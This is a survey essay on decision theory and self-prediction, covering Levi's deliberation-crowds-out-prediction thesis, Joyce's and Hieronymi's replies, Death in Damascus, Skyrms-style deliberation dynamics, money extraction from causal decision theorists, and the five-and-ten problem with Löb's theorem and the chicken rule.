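Rabinowicz replies that wanting a package doesn't imply wanting each part. A motorist stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. In the same way, the agent may want to buy the ticket and do B without being willing to pay a full dollar for the ticket alone. Levi answers that his agent controls the whole package, so she has no such doubt. If she has to assess the ticket by itself, she is treating her act as outside her control, so she isn't deliberating about it.

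This answer keeps the betting rate at 1 but makes it a poor guide to what she believes. She pays the full dollar because she can make sure the ticket wins, and she would pay it no matter how unsure she had been a minute earlier. Levi himself says that his argument depends on equating the betting rate with a probability, so someone who rejects that equation need not accept his conclusion.

One version of the argument does not rely on bets. If an agent is sure that she will choose rationally and has worked out that B is better than A, she is sure that she won't do A. The argument then depends on whether this certainty stops A from being an option. Erik Carlson has pointed out that someone may be certain she won't do a thing only because she is certain she won't think about it, while believing that she might do it if she thought about it.

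Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. She distinguishes an outcome that an agent is certain of from one that the agent's decisions can't affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a terminal illness whatever she does. She is uncertain whether the illness will develop, but she can't decide whether it does. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner because she is certain that she will decide to. Her marriage still depends on her decision, so it would be absurd for her to sit back and wait for it. By the same reasoning, an agent may be certain she won't do A only because she expects to reject it. The advice to choose the best option isn't empty for her, since it explains why she rejects A.

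To address the suspicion that the woman is certain only because she has already decided, Hieronymi describes a person whose close friend is confident that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend's judgement and believes the prediction, but doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting that her friend expects her to see. As she comes to see them, she has no need to suspend her belief in the prediction, and her trust in her friend can only grow. If this case is possible, even the weak thesis is false. It doesn't follow that predicting a decision can replace making it. Hieronymi insists that the two are distinct because they answer different questions, whether I will adopt and whether to adopt, and different reasons bear on each.

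### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, claims that an agent needs beliefs about her own acts to understand herself as free. He agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is a bad argument. But he thinks such beliefs help to explain how a decision leads to an act, even though they don't justify the act.

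On Joyce's account, an agent becomes more confident that she will decide on A as A comes to look better to her, and when she becomes certain of it she has decided. He argues that each gain in confidence is itself evidence for the belief, because such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so she is not just believing what she likes without evidence. He takes this idea from David Velleman, who in 1989 called it epistemic freedom. An agent has epistemic freedom about her next act if she may believe any of several things about it, because whichever one she believes will come true.

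In terms of the response functions described earlier, such an agent is compliant towards her own forecasts. Either belief about the buttons would be a fixed point, so the evidence doesn't determine which she should hold, and she is free to choose on other grounds.

Bob has no such freedom, because whenever he becomes certain what his next press will be, he does something else. Amanda Askell's essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* allows Bob to be both the one who makes the prediction and the one who defies it. If deciding is the same as becoming certain of what one will do, as Joyce's account suggests, then Bob can never finish deciding if he defies all his own certainties.

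Askell calls her conclusion "deliberation limits prediction". It is weaker than Levi's thesis because it allows that agents can often forecast their own choices correctly while deliberating, but stronger because it also covers forecasts by other people. She also disputes Joyce's claim that one's own forecast is always a bad reason to act. Joyce relies on the fact that the probability of an act drops out of the calculation of its expected value. But if Bob enjoys defying forecasts, part of the value of pressing right is the pleasure of defying his own expectation that he would press left. His expectation then affects how good the act is, so he makes no mistake by taking it into account.

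If Bob followed Levi's advice and had no forecast of his own, he could press either button without proving himself wrong. But a rule against forecasting doesn't by itself stop him from noticing which way he is leaning, and it doesn't remove the word on the researchers' screen.

### Evidence about one's own act, and causes

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Ramsey distinguished trying to discover whether something is true from being able to make it true. Levi and Spohn use the word "belief" only for the results of discovery, so they don't count an intention as a belief. Joyce thinks that forming an intention partly consists in forming a belief, though an unusual kind of belief. In 2007 he wrote that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her acts to her prior evidence about them. Liu and Price regard this as Levi's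 thesis in other terms, and as the part of it worth keeping.

They don't think self-fulfilment explains why a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about her own choice. If each face of a coin were printed with the sentence "This face has come up", the sentence that landed on top would be bound to be true, but someone with good evidence that the coin is biased should still use it before the toss. They take their own explanation from Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather and not her own mind. If you ask what she is going to do, she considers what would be best to do, and her answer gives her the forecast. She can't use the forecast as a reason while she is still deciding, because it has to come from her reasons.

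This explains how people normally answer the question, but it may not rule out the other way. Hieronymi's woman can believe her friend's prediction while she is still weighing her own reasons.

This view is linked to causation because an agent who sets aside the evidence about why she might act is left with only the act's effects to consider. Suppose that patients who take a certain drug die sooner than those who don't, but only because doctors give it to the sickest. A patient deciding whether to take it shouldn't treat her own choice as a sign of how ill she is. If she ignores what usually leads people to take the drug, taking it bears on her chance of dying only through the drug's effects. Price wrote in 1993 that an agent treats her free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects, and Pearl's do operator similarly removes the links between an act and its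 usual causes in a causal model.

An evidential theory whose agents set this evidence aside will often agree with CDT. In Newcomb's problem, if the million isn't an effect of taking one box, a free choice should leave the probability of a full box unchanged, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. An agent who keeps the 99 per cent connection between her choice and the box's contents must either count the million as partly an effect of her choice or deny that free acts are independent of everything but their effects. Spohn himself later argued on causal grounds for taking one box. So the view explains why deliberation and causal judgement usually go together, but it doesn't settle whether she should take one box or both.

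### Forecasting one's own failures

*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (Hájek 2016) rejects the thesis entirely. Hájek rebuts arguments for it from agency, from the emptiness of rational choice, from betting and from the structure of decision theory. According to one argument from agency, an agent who forecasts her own act denies that she is free. Hájek answers that a bookmaker can offer odds on the agent's act without denying that she is free, so it is unclear why the agent would deny her own freedom by agreeing with those odds.

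In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies with two cases from Berislav Marušić. In one, a woman is deciding whether to train for a marathon, and she has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In the other, she would certainly keep up the training but has a 30 per cent chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the woman can decide to keep training and not to win the lottery, so if she treats her record as she treats the lottery, she may give up on something that was within her power. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The woman's record still matters, for example as a reason to find a training partner.

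Her cases best support advice about how to use a forecast. They don't directly support Levi's thesis, because the woman's possible failure would come in the months ahead, and Levi allows her to predict her later choices.

An example from Stephen White (2025), which Hieronymi discusses, also suggests that the problem is how people use their forecasts. Pierre knows that he is bad at keeping secrets and will probably reveal what a friend has told him. In one version, he tells the secret now because he'll tell it sooner or later and may as well enjoy the attention. In the other, he tells it now because he expects to let it out later, when it would hurt his friend much more. Both versions rely on the same forecast, so a general ban on self-forecasts would condemn both, but only the first Pierre uses his weakness as an excuse for doing what he already knows he shouldn't.

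### What the thesis costs each theory

EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each act. The usual definition of the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box is

P(full and one box) / P(one box).

The the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes only that box is usually defined as a ratio, with the probability that she takes only that box as the denominator. If she has no probability for that act, the ratio is undefined. Rabinowicz, following a suggestion of Spohn's, replies that she can have the conditional probability without having probabilities for her acts. She may be 99 per cent confident that the box is full if she takes it alone, while having no view about whether she will. Treating conditional probabilities as basic also lets EDT evaluate an act that she is certain she won't do, for which the ratio would require dividing by zero. Richard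 Jeffrey's original version of EDT would need revision to allow this, since it assigns probabilities to acts along with everything else.

Levi also argues that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. Suppose the agent learns that 99 per cent of the people who found the box full had taken one box, and 99 per cent of those who found it empty had taken both. If half of all boxes are full, a person who takes one box has a 99 per cent chance of the million. If only one box in a hundred is full, she has a 50 per cent chance. To work out her chances, she therefore needs a probability that her own box is full, and together with the predictor's record this implies a probability for her own choice. The objection doesn't apply if the problem directly states the chance of a full box given each choice, as the earlier calculations did.

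The strong thesis is harder for CDT to accommodate than CDT's formula suggests. In the version that Huttegger (2023) sets out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, CDT weights outcomes by the unconditional probability of each state, such as the box being full. Joyce says that nothing in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts, and the formula contains no probability of an act. But an agent who has a probability for the box being full, and accepts that her choice is evidence about the box, can calculate the probability of her own act, as the 25.5 per cent example showed. If the strong thesis forbids her to have that probability, she has to give up either the probability of the state or what she knows about the predictor. In Newcomb's problem CDT can do without the probability of the state, because taking both boxes is better whatever the box contains. But where the better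 act depends on which state is more likely, CDT would have nothing to recommend without it.

Choosing between policies avoids this difficulty in simple cases, because the agent calculates the chance of a full box separately for each policy and doesn't need to know how likely she is to have each one. Levi raises a different problem for policies that cover several occasions. If an agent can only predict her later choices, she can't choose them now as parts of a plan, so choosing a whole plan at the start is not equivalent to choosing step by step.

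Game theorists usually assume that every player knows that all the players are rational, which implies that each player knows that she herself is rational. If she can also work out which acts are rational, she knows that she won't do any of the irrational ones, which contradicts the weak thesis. For games in which each player moves once, Rabinowicz thinks it is enough to assume that each player believes the others are rational, believes that they believe the same of her, and so on. He is less sure how to replace Robert Aumann's assumption that players start with shared probabilities for everyone's acts, their own included.

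The strong thesis is most damaging to theories in which an agent repeatedly revises the probability that she will do each act as she deliberates. It rules these theories out, because without such probabilities she has nothing to revise. Huttegger, who develops one of these theories, sets the dispute aside and assumes that agents can have probabilities for their own acts during deliberation.

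## The view that self-forecasts should be revised until they settle

If an agent may forecast her own choice, she needs to know what to do when the forecast gives her a reason to choose differently. Bob defies forecasts because he enjoys it, but in 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described someone who wants only to stay alive and has a reason to defy any forecast she makes.

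### Death in Damascus

A traveller meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or ride through the night to Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death used very reliable predictions to choose which city to write in his appointment book, and he can't change the entry now. She will die if she is in that city tomorrow and live if she is in the other.

Under CDT, she should choose the city where Death is less likely to be, because her choice doesn't affect where he will be. But if she becomes sure that she will ride to Aleppo, she must conclude that Death will be there, and staying looks better. If she becomes sure that she will stay, riding to Aleppo looks better. So she is contrary towards her own forecasts, although she doesn't want to prove anyone wrong. EDT doesn't have this instability, because she expects to die in whichever city she chooses and so has no reason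 to pay for a horse.

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should make ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best once the agent is sure she will make them. An agent tests a choice by supposing that she is certain to make it, working out what else she should then believe, and comparing her options again using those beliefs. If she uses CDT to compare them, only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem.

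In Damascus neither choice passes. In other problems several do. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, imagines a predictor who has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to be there tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to be there. Whichever town the agent is sure she will end up in, she thinks the money is in that town, so both choices are ratifiable. (Ratifiability also appears in a theorem about the policies that programs can settle on when they learn from rewards.)

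### Revising the forecast step by step

Brian Skyrms worked out a more gradual method in a book published in 1990, and Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, built on it. The agent deliberates as follows:

1. She uses her current self-forecast to estimate how likely each state of the world is, such as Death being in Aleppo.
2. She calculates the causal expected value of each act.
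3. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the acts that look better.
4. She repeats this until the forecast stops changing.

Suppose that survival is worth 10 to the traveller, dying is worth 0, the ride to Aleppo costs 1, and Death's predictions are perfect. Let p be her probability that she will go to Aleppo. Because the predictions are perfect, p is also her probability that Death will be there. Staying is worth 10p, and going is worth

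10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p.

If she starts with p at 20 per cent, staying is worth 2 and going is worth 7, so she should raise p. One of Skyrms's rules, which Fusco gives in an appendix, specifies by how much. The traveller first averages the two values, weighting each by her current probability of doing that act:

0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.

Going is better than this average by 4, and staying is worse than it. Her new probability of going is (0.2k + 4) / (k + 4), where a larger k means smaller steps. If k is 10, p rises to 42.9 per cent. In later rounds it rises to 44.2 and then 44.7, approaching 45. At p = 0.45 both acts are worth 4.5, so she has no reason to revise further. If she had started above 45 per cent, staying would have looked better and p would have fallen.

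If the steps are too large, p may never settle. When k is 1, it jumps from 20 per cent to 84, then to 11, then to 87, and never converges. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, therefore require that she become more confident that she will choose the attractive act without at once becoming certain of it. In their version, her life is worth $1,000, the journey costs $1, and she settles on a 49.95 per cent chance of fleeing.

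### What to do once the forecast has settled

The 45 per cent is a belief about what the traveller will do. Her two options now look equally good, so this belief gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Levinstein and Soares report that Joyce thinks the traveller may choose either, while Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what she should believe at this point. Levinstein and Soares find Arntzenius's answer unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

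Something other than her calculation has to break the tie. Harper wrote that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". But if Death can foresee how the tie breaks, she dies whichever city she goes to, and 45 per cent of the time she has also paid for the ride. She valued both acts at 4.5, but someone who knew how Death works would expect her to average −0.45.

The settled forecast is also accurate only if the tie breaks towards Aleppo 45 per cent of the time. If the traveller knows she always stays when she can't decide, she should be sure she will stay, and then Aleppo looks better again. The reflective oracle had a similar limitation, since its answers were consistent only if it randomised with exactly the right odds.

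An example in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that settling can leave an agent worse off even when a safe option is available. The agent may take one of three boxes. A demon who is very good at predicting such choices has filled them as follows.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
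| Agent takes green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Agent takes transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she thinks the three predictions are equally likely, the red box looks best. As she becomes more confident that she will take it, the green box begins to look better. She settles on a two-thirds chance of taking the red box and a one-third chance of taking the green box, and values each box at £110. If either choice is then permissible, she may take the green box. If the demon foresaw this, the box contains £70, although she could have had £100 for certain.

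### The argument for revising first

Joyce defends the method by arguing that an agent should base her decision on all the information she can get without giving anything up. The traveller usually does what looks best to her, so calculating that going is worth 7 and staying is worth 2 gives her evidence that she is more likely to go than she thought, and that Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. If she leaves at once, she ignores this evidence, like a doctor who orders a test and then prescribes before reading the result.

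She can use the evidence without giving up CDT. In each round she asks how well each act would turn out given where Death already is. Her likely choice is evidence about where he is, but she never supposes that choosing differently would move him. For the same reason, the method doesn't lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. As she becomes more confident that she will take both, she becomes less confident that the million is there. This lowers the value of both acts by the same amount, so taking both stays $1,000 ahead.

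Some evidentialists hoped that this kind of reflection would make EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger reports that Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that whatever allows a predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Skyrms showed that deliberation doesn't always make the choice uninformative in this way. Huttegger builds models in which it does so more often, and concludes that EDT and CDT then conflict only if the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

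Joyce gives a good reason not to act on the first calculation. His argument is less helpful to someone who has used all her evidence and is left with a tie. It also requires her to have a forecast of her own act, which Levi and Spohn wouldn't allow.

### Egan's button

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases in which CDT seems to recommend an act that the agent will regret as soon as she has done it. In one, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, and he thinks hardly anyone but a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it can't turn him into a psychopath, so CDT uses his present low estimate of the chance that he is one, and appears to recommend pressing. Many people think this would be foolish, because pressing would give him strong evidence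 that he was about to die.

To see what revision changes, suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 20 to Paul, dying is worth −80, and leaving things alone is worth 0. He thinks that 80 per cent of the people who would press are psychopaths and that nobody else is. If x is the chance that he will press, the chance that he is a psychopath is 0.8x, and pressing is worth

20(1 − 0.8x) − 80(0.8x) = 20 − 80x.

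At the start he gives himself a 5 per cent chance of pressing, so pressing is worth 16. This makes him more inclined to press, which makes him more worried about what he is. When his estimate of the chance that he will press reaches 25 per cent, pressing is worth nothing, and he settles there. If he were certain that he would press, pressing would be worth −60.

Joyce replies that Egan misapplies CDT by making people choose before they have taken in all the available information about what their acts would cause. Paul's numbers partly support Joyce, because CDT no longer requires Paul to press once his self-forecast has settled. But if either act is then permitted, Paul may still press while thinking it 80 per cent likely that he is killing himself. Someone who thought pressing plainly irrational won't be content with a theory that permits it.

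Bales (2020) defends CDT differently in *Intentions and instability*, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. This leaves causal theorists with the question of what counts as an option.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) makes the ride free and gives the traveller a third option. For a small fee d, a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide which city she goes to. Death can predict whether she will accept the offer but not how the coin will land, so accepting gives her an even chance of survival.

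Let a be her probability that Death is in Aleppo. If survival is still worth 10, staying is worth 10a, going is worth 10(1 − a), and the coin is worth 5 − d. The first two values always average 5, so at least one is higher than the coin's, and CDT never ranks the coin first, however she revises her forecast. Yet travellers who buy the coin toss survive half the time, while those who pick a city themselves die.

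Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out the proof in full but defends CDT. Lu thinks the story needs to explain how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss. Given such an explanation, Lu thinks it is no longer clear that the agent should buy the toss.

Schwarz replies more specifically in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. CDT seems to leave the traveller undecided between the cities, so her fate depends on whether Death can foresee how her indecision ends. Schwarz compares the average payoffs in four cases.

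| What Death can predict | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how her indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how her indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, her own indecision randomizes her choice for free. She does worse there if she follows EDT, because she pays for the merchant's coin or goes to a city where Death is waiting. Only the third case supports Ahmed.

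Schwarz then argues that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision in the third case, where no choice and no state of indecision is stable. An undecided traveller can be certain that she will die, so every definite option looks better than staying undecided. But if she is sure that she will buy the toss, she can't tell where Death is, and going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance without the fee.

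He finds this awkward, but he also thinks it makes buying the toss less obviously right. Suppose she must give up both her arms for the toss. If she is nearly sure that she will do so, riding straight to Aleppo looks much better. But if she rides to Aleppo for this reason, Death will have foreseen her choice, and she will keep her arms but lose her life. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may have nothing to recommend here, or that a further rule could rank the unstable states by how good each one looks to an agent in that state. That rule would rank buying the toss first, as Ahmed wanted, but it is an addition to CDT.

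### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

A seller who could predict her customers would have a motive to arrange a situation like the one with Death and his appointment book. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe how. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right.

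Whichever box he buys, there is a 25 per cent chance that it contains the money, so the seller expects to make

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

The buyer should expect to lose the same amount, and under EDT he buys nothing.

Under CDT he starts from his beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

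Revising his forecast first doesn't help him. If he settles on an even chance of buying each box, he still thinks each has at least a 50% chance of containing the money, so buying either one looks better than buying neither. Ratifiability doesn't help either, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he is sure he will buy neither, buying either one looks better, because he thinks both probably contain money.

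In a second version the buyer loses money for certain. On Sunday the seller makes her prediction, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her 20 cents. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers.

### How causal theorists can reply

When critics complain that two-boxers end up poor, causal theorists reply that the two-boxers faced an empty box and did the best they could. That reply is harder to give here, because the buyer could have declined to buy and lost nothing.

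They might deny that anyone could predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any accuracy above 50 per cent is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer thinks that at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, so he pays $1. The box he buys contains the money 45 per cent of the time, so she makes 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which suggests that many people are predictable enough.

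A buyer would make money from the seller's original offer by tossing a coin that she can't predict. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying the box that looks best, so a buyer who always breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and he loses money. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a buyer who follows CDT wouldn't toss one.

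A causal theorist could defend CDT against the Monday version by pointing out that its advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem. The agent has a causal reason to pay to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor has studied her, but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence in Newcomb's problem, because binding herself can no longer affect what is in the box once the prediction is made. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because he treats Tuesday's purchase as something to predict on Monday and something to choose on Tuesday. If he could choose a plan for both days on Monday, he would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but planning ahead wouldn't protect him from the original offer, which involves only one choice.

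A more promising change is to let the buyer use several probability distributions and judge each option by its worst case, as infra-Bayesianism does with policies. On one distribution the first box is probably empty, and on another the second box is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is better on every distribution. He therefore avoids losing money to the seller while keeping the central commitment of CDT, but he no longer has a single probability for what each box contains.

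Fusco defends revision against a different objection, which Adam Elga raised in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022). Suppose an agent is very confident that certain deterministic laws are true. She is offered a bet that pays if she raises her hand and the laws are true, or if she keeps it down and they are false. It seems clear that she should raise her hand. In a second problem, she gets a large prize if the distant past was one that, under those laws, leads her to raise her hand. She also gets a small prize if she keeps it down. She can't affect the past, so according to CDT she should keep it down.

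Elga proved that, on certain assumptions, no single set of beliefs supports both choices. Roughly, if the laws remain likely to be true whichever act she supposes she performs, the past must vary with the act. But then the large prize gives her a reason to raise her hand in the second problem.

Fusco answers that the agent may start both problems with the same beliefs but have different ones by the time she acts. The prizes affect what she expects to do, and this affects what she thinks the laws and the past imply about her. For a simpler example, suppose the agent in the two towns problem begins with a 75 per cent chance of staying in Hoboken, so that staying is worth $7.50 and going to Secaucus is worth $3.75. Under Skyrms's rules she becomes certain that she will stay. Now suppose instead that the predictor paid $20 into her bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and that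 $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is then always worth $5 more, so she becomes certain that she will go. Both choices are causally best by the time she makes them.

The first of these outcomes also shows how much can depend on where she starts. She ends up with $10 in Hoboken, although she would have found $15 in Secaucus if she had come to expect to go there. Skyrms's rules don't take her there, because each small increase in her probability of going to Secaucus would at first lower the average value of her options, weighted by how likely she is to take them. That average would fall from about $6.56 to $6 before rising to $15. Fusco would allow her to accept this temporary fall, and then to make any choice that is ratifiable once it is over.

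But Fusco requires a ratifiable choice only when one exists. A buyer facing the two $1 boxes has none unless he can randomise without the seller foreseeing it, so Fusco's proposal doesn't determine whether he should buy.

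## Agents that do whatever they can prove they will not do

The traveller in Damascus can't settle on a city because each forecast of her own choice makes the other city look better. A self-forecast can also keep an agent in a bad choice. Suppose an agent is sure that it will take the worse of two options. To evaluate the better one, it has to work out what would follow from something it believes won't happen. If it wrongly concludes that the better option would turn out badly, it will take the worse one, as it expected.

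The simplest example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that takes the $5 even though it knows its own code, knows the rule that fixes the payoffs and makes no logical errors.

### A proof that makes itself true

The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars". If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. If it finds no such proof before it stops searching, it takes the ten.

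We would expect the program to take the ten, since the ten pays more. But in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" are both true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, implies that the program can prove the damaging statement. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to similar systems that can express facts about programs and proofs as facts about numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In symbols, where □P means that P is provable,

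□(□P → P) → □P.

A reliable system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because it seems that such a system should be able to prove that statement for every P.

A simpler case, adapted from the essay *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, shows how this can go wrong. A man adopts the rule "if I can prove that I will pour my coffee down the sink, I'll pour it down the sink; otherwise I'll drink it". Because he knows his own rule, he can prove that if he can prove he will pour the coffee away, then he will pour it away. By Löb's theorem, he can therefore prove that he will pour it away, so he does, even though he has no objection to the coffee.

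In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Given enough time, the program finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the program takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
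5. The program can prove step 4 from its own code and the rule for payoffs. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.
6. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and P is true, but only because the program acts on the proof. Giving the program more time doesn't help, because finding the proof takes a long search.

The argument depends on what the agent knows about its own search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that looks for a separate proof about each act. To reach the bad conclusion, this agent must know that it would find a proof of "the ten pays nothing" before any proof that the ten pays something else. Otherwise the same reasoning would also prove that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

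A programmer might therefore try to avoid the problem by having the agent look for short proofs first. This works with two banknotes, because it is easy to prove that the ten pays $10. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* explains why it may fail when the payoff from the better act depends on a long calculation. A proof of the actual payoff has to work through the calculation, whereas a spurious proof may be shorter because it is about an act that the agent never performs and can skip the calculation.

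Slepnev also constructs an agent that checks each proof it receives and acts on the valid ones. A hostile supplier can give this agent a valid proof that the worse act is best. So an agent can choose the worse act even after checking that its reasoning is correct.

An agent that only wants a good enough result avoids the trap. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that performs an act once it has proved that the act will pay at least a fixed amount, such as $7. A spurious proof can't lead this agent to take the five, because the proof would have to show that the five pays at least $7, which would be false if the agent took it. Spurious proofs are possible only for acts that the agent doesn't perform, which this agent never needs to consider.

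Realistic agents will seldom be able to prove that an act is the best one available, but Fallenstein points out that the problem also affects an agent that keeps to a default unless it can prove that something else is better. If taking the ten is the default, a spurious proof that the ten pays only $1 is enough to make the agent switch to the five.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy in which the agent, before comparing payoffs, checks for each act whether it can prove that it won't do that act. If it finds such a proof, it does the act at once. Writers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

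Suppose an agent with the chicken rule had a spurious proof that taking the ten pays nothing. It could also prove from the payoff rule that taking the ten pays $10. It can't get both amounts, so the two proofs together would show that it won't take the ten. The chicken rule would then make it take the ten, and its system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, there can't be such a spurious proof. The agent finds only that the five pays $5 and the ten pays $10, so it takes the ten.

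For an agent with a finite search, it is enough to assume that the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Such an agent's run is an ordinary calculation, which the system can trace line by line. If the agent found a short proof that it won't take the ten and therefore took it, the system could also prove that it took the ten, which would be a contradiction. Someone who traces the whole run can still prove that the agent won't take the five. But that proof has to include a record of the search, so it is too long for the search to find. (The check for the chicken rule also has to cover slightly longer proofs than the comparison of payoffs does, so that it catches whatever the comparison would imply.)

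The agent is set to do whatever it proves it will not do, but it never has to, because the chicken rule prevents such proofs from arising. Bob, by contrast, defies forecasts about himself and so makes them wrong.

Nesov's rule protects the agent from beliefs that go unrefuted only because it acts on them. Without the rule, an agent that concludes that the ten pays nothing doesn't take it, so it never refutes that conclusion. With the rule, an agent that had ruled out the ten would take it and get $10. The rule also produces something like the earlier weak thesis, that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. Levi treats this as a condition of deliberation, while Nesov builds it into the program.

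The rule repaired a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), the form of policy choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Dai's agent calculates how much it should expect to get if its program always follows a certain policy. Slepnev turned this calculation into a search for proofs. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor runs the agent's program and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the program outputs "one box". The agent can prove that it gets $1,000,000 if its program outputs "one box" and $1,000 if it outputs "two boxes". With the chicken rule, it proves no other payoff for either output, so it takes one box. The output doesn't cause the money to be in the box, but the proofs don't distinguish causes from other connections.

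### Versions without a separate check

Other versions rely on provability logic, which logicians use to study what arithmetical theories can express about their own proofs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. These "modal" agents rank outcomes from best to worst. They look for an act that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second best, and so on, and they do the first act they find. They don't need a separate chicken rule. If a modal agent could prove that it won't take the ten, it could also prove that taking the ten leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false assumption, and so it would take the ten.

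Benson-Tilsen proves that a narrow class of agents must work this way. For each act, such an agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove the act would yield. An oracle tells it which statements are provable, and the payoff depends only on what it does. Suppose it tries $0 first for the ten and $5 first for the five. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, and take the five. So if there is a proof that it won't take the ten, it won't take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

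The argument fails if the agent tries $10 first as the payoff for taking the ten, because a proof that it won't take the ten would lead it to record $10 and take the ten. Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent of this kind can be sure of choosing the best act in every such problem only if it starts each list with the highest possible payoff. Starting with the highest payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule.

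For any problem in which the payoff provably depends only on the act, some set of true axioms would let a modal agent find the best act. But no single program does as well as possible on every such problem, because someone can build an environment that computes what that program would do and rewards only a different act.

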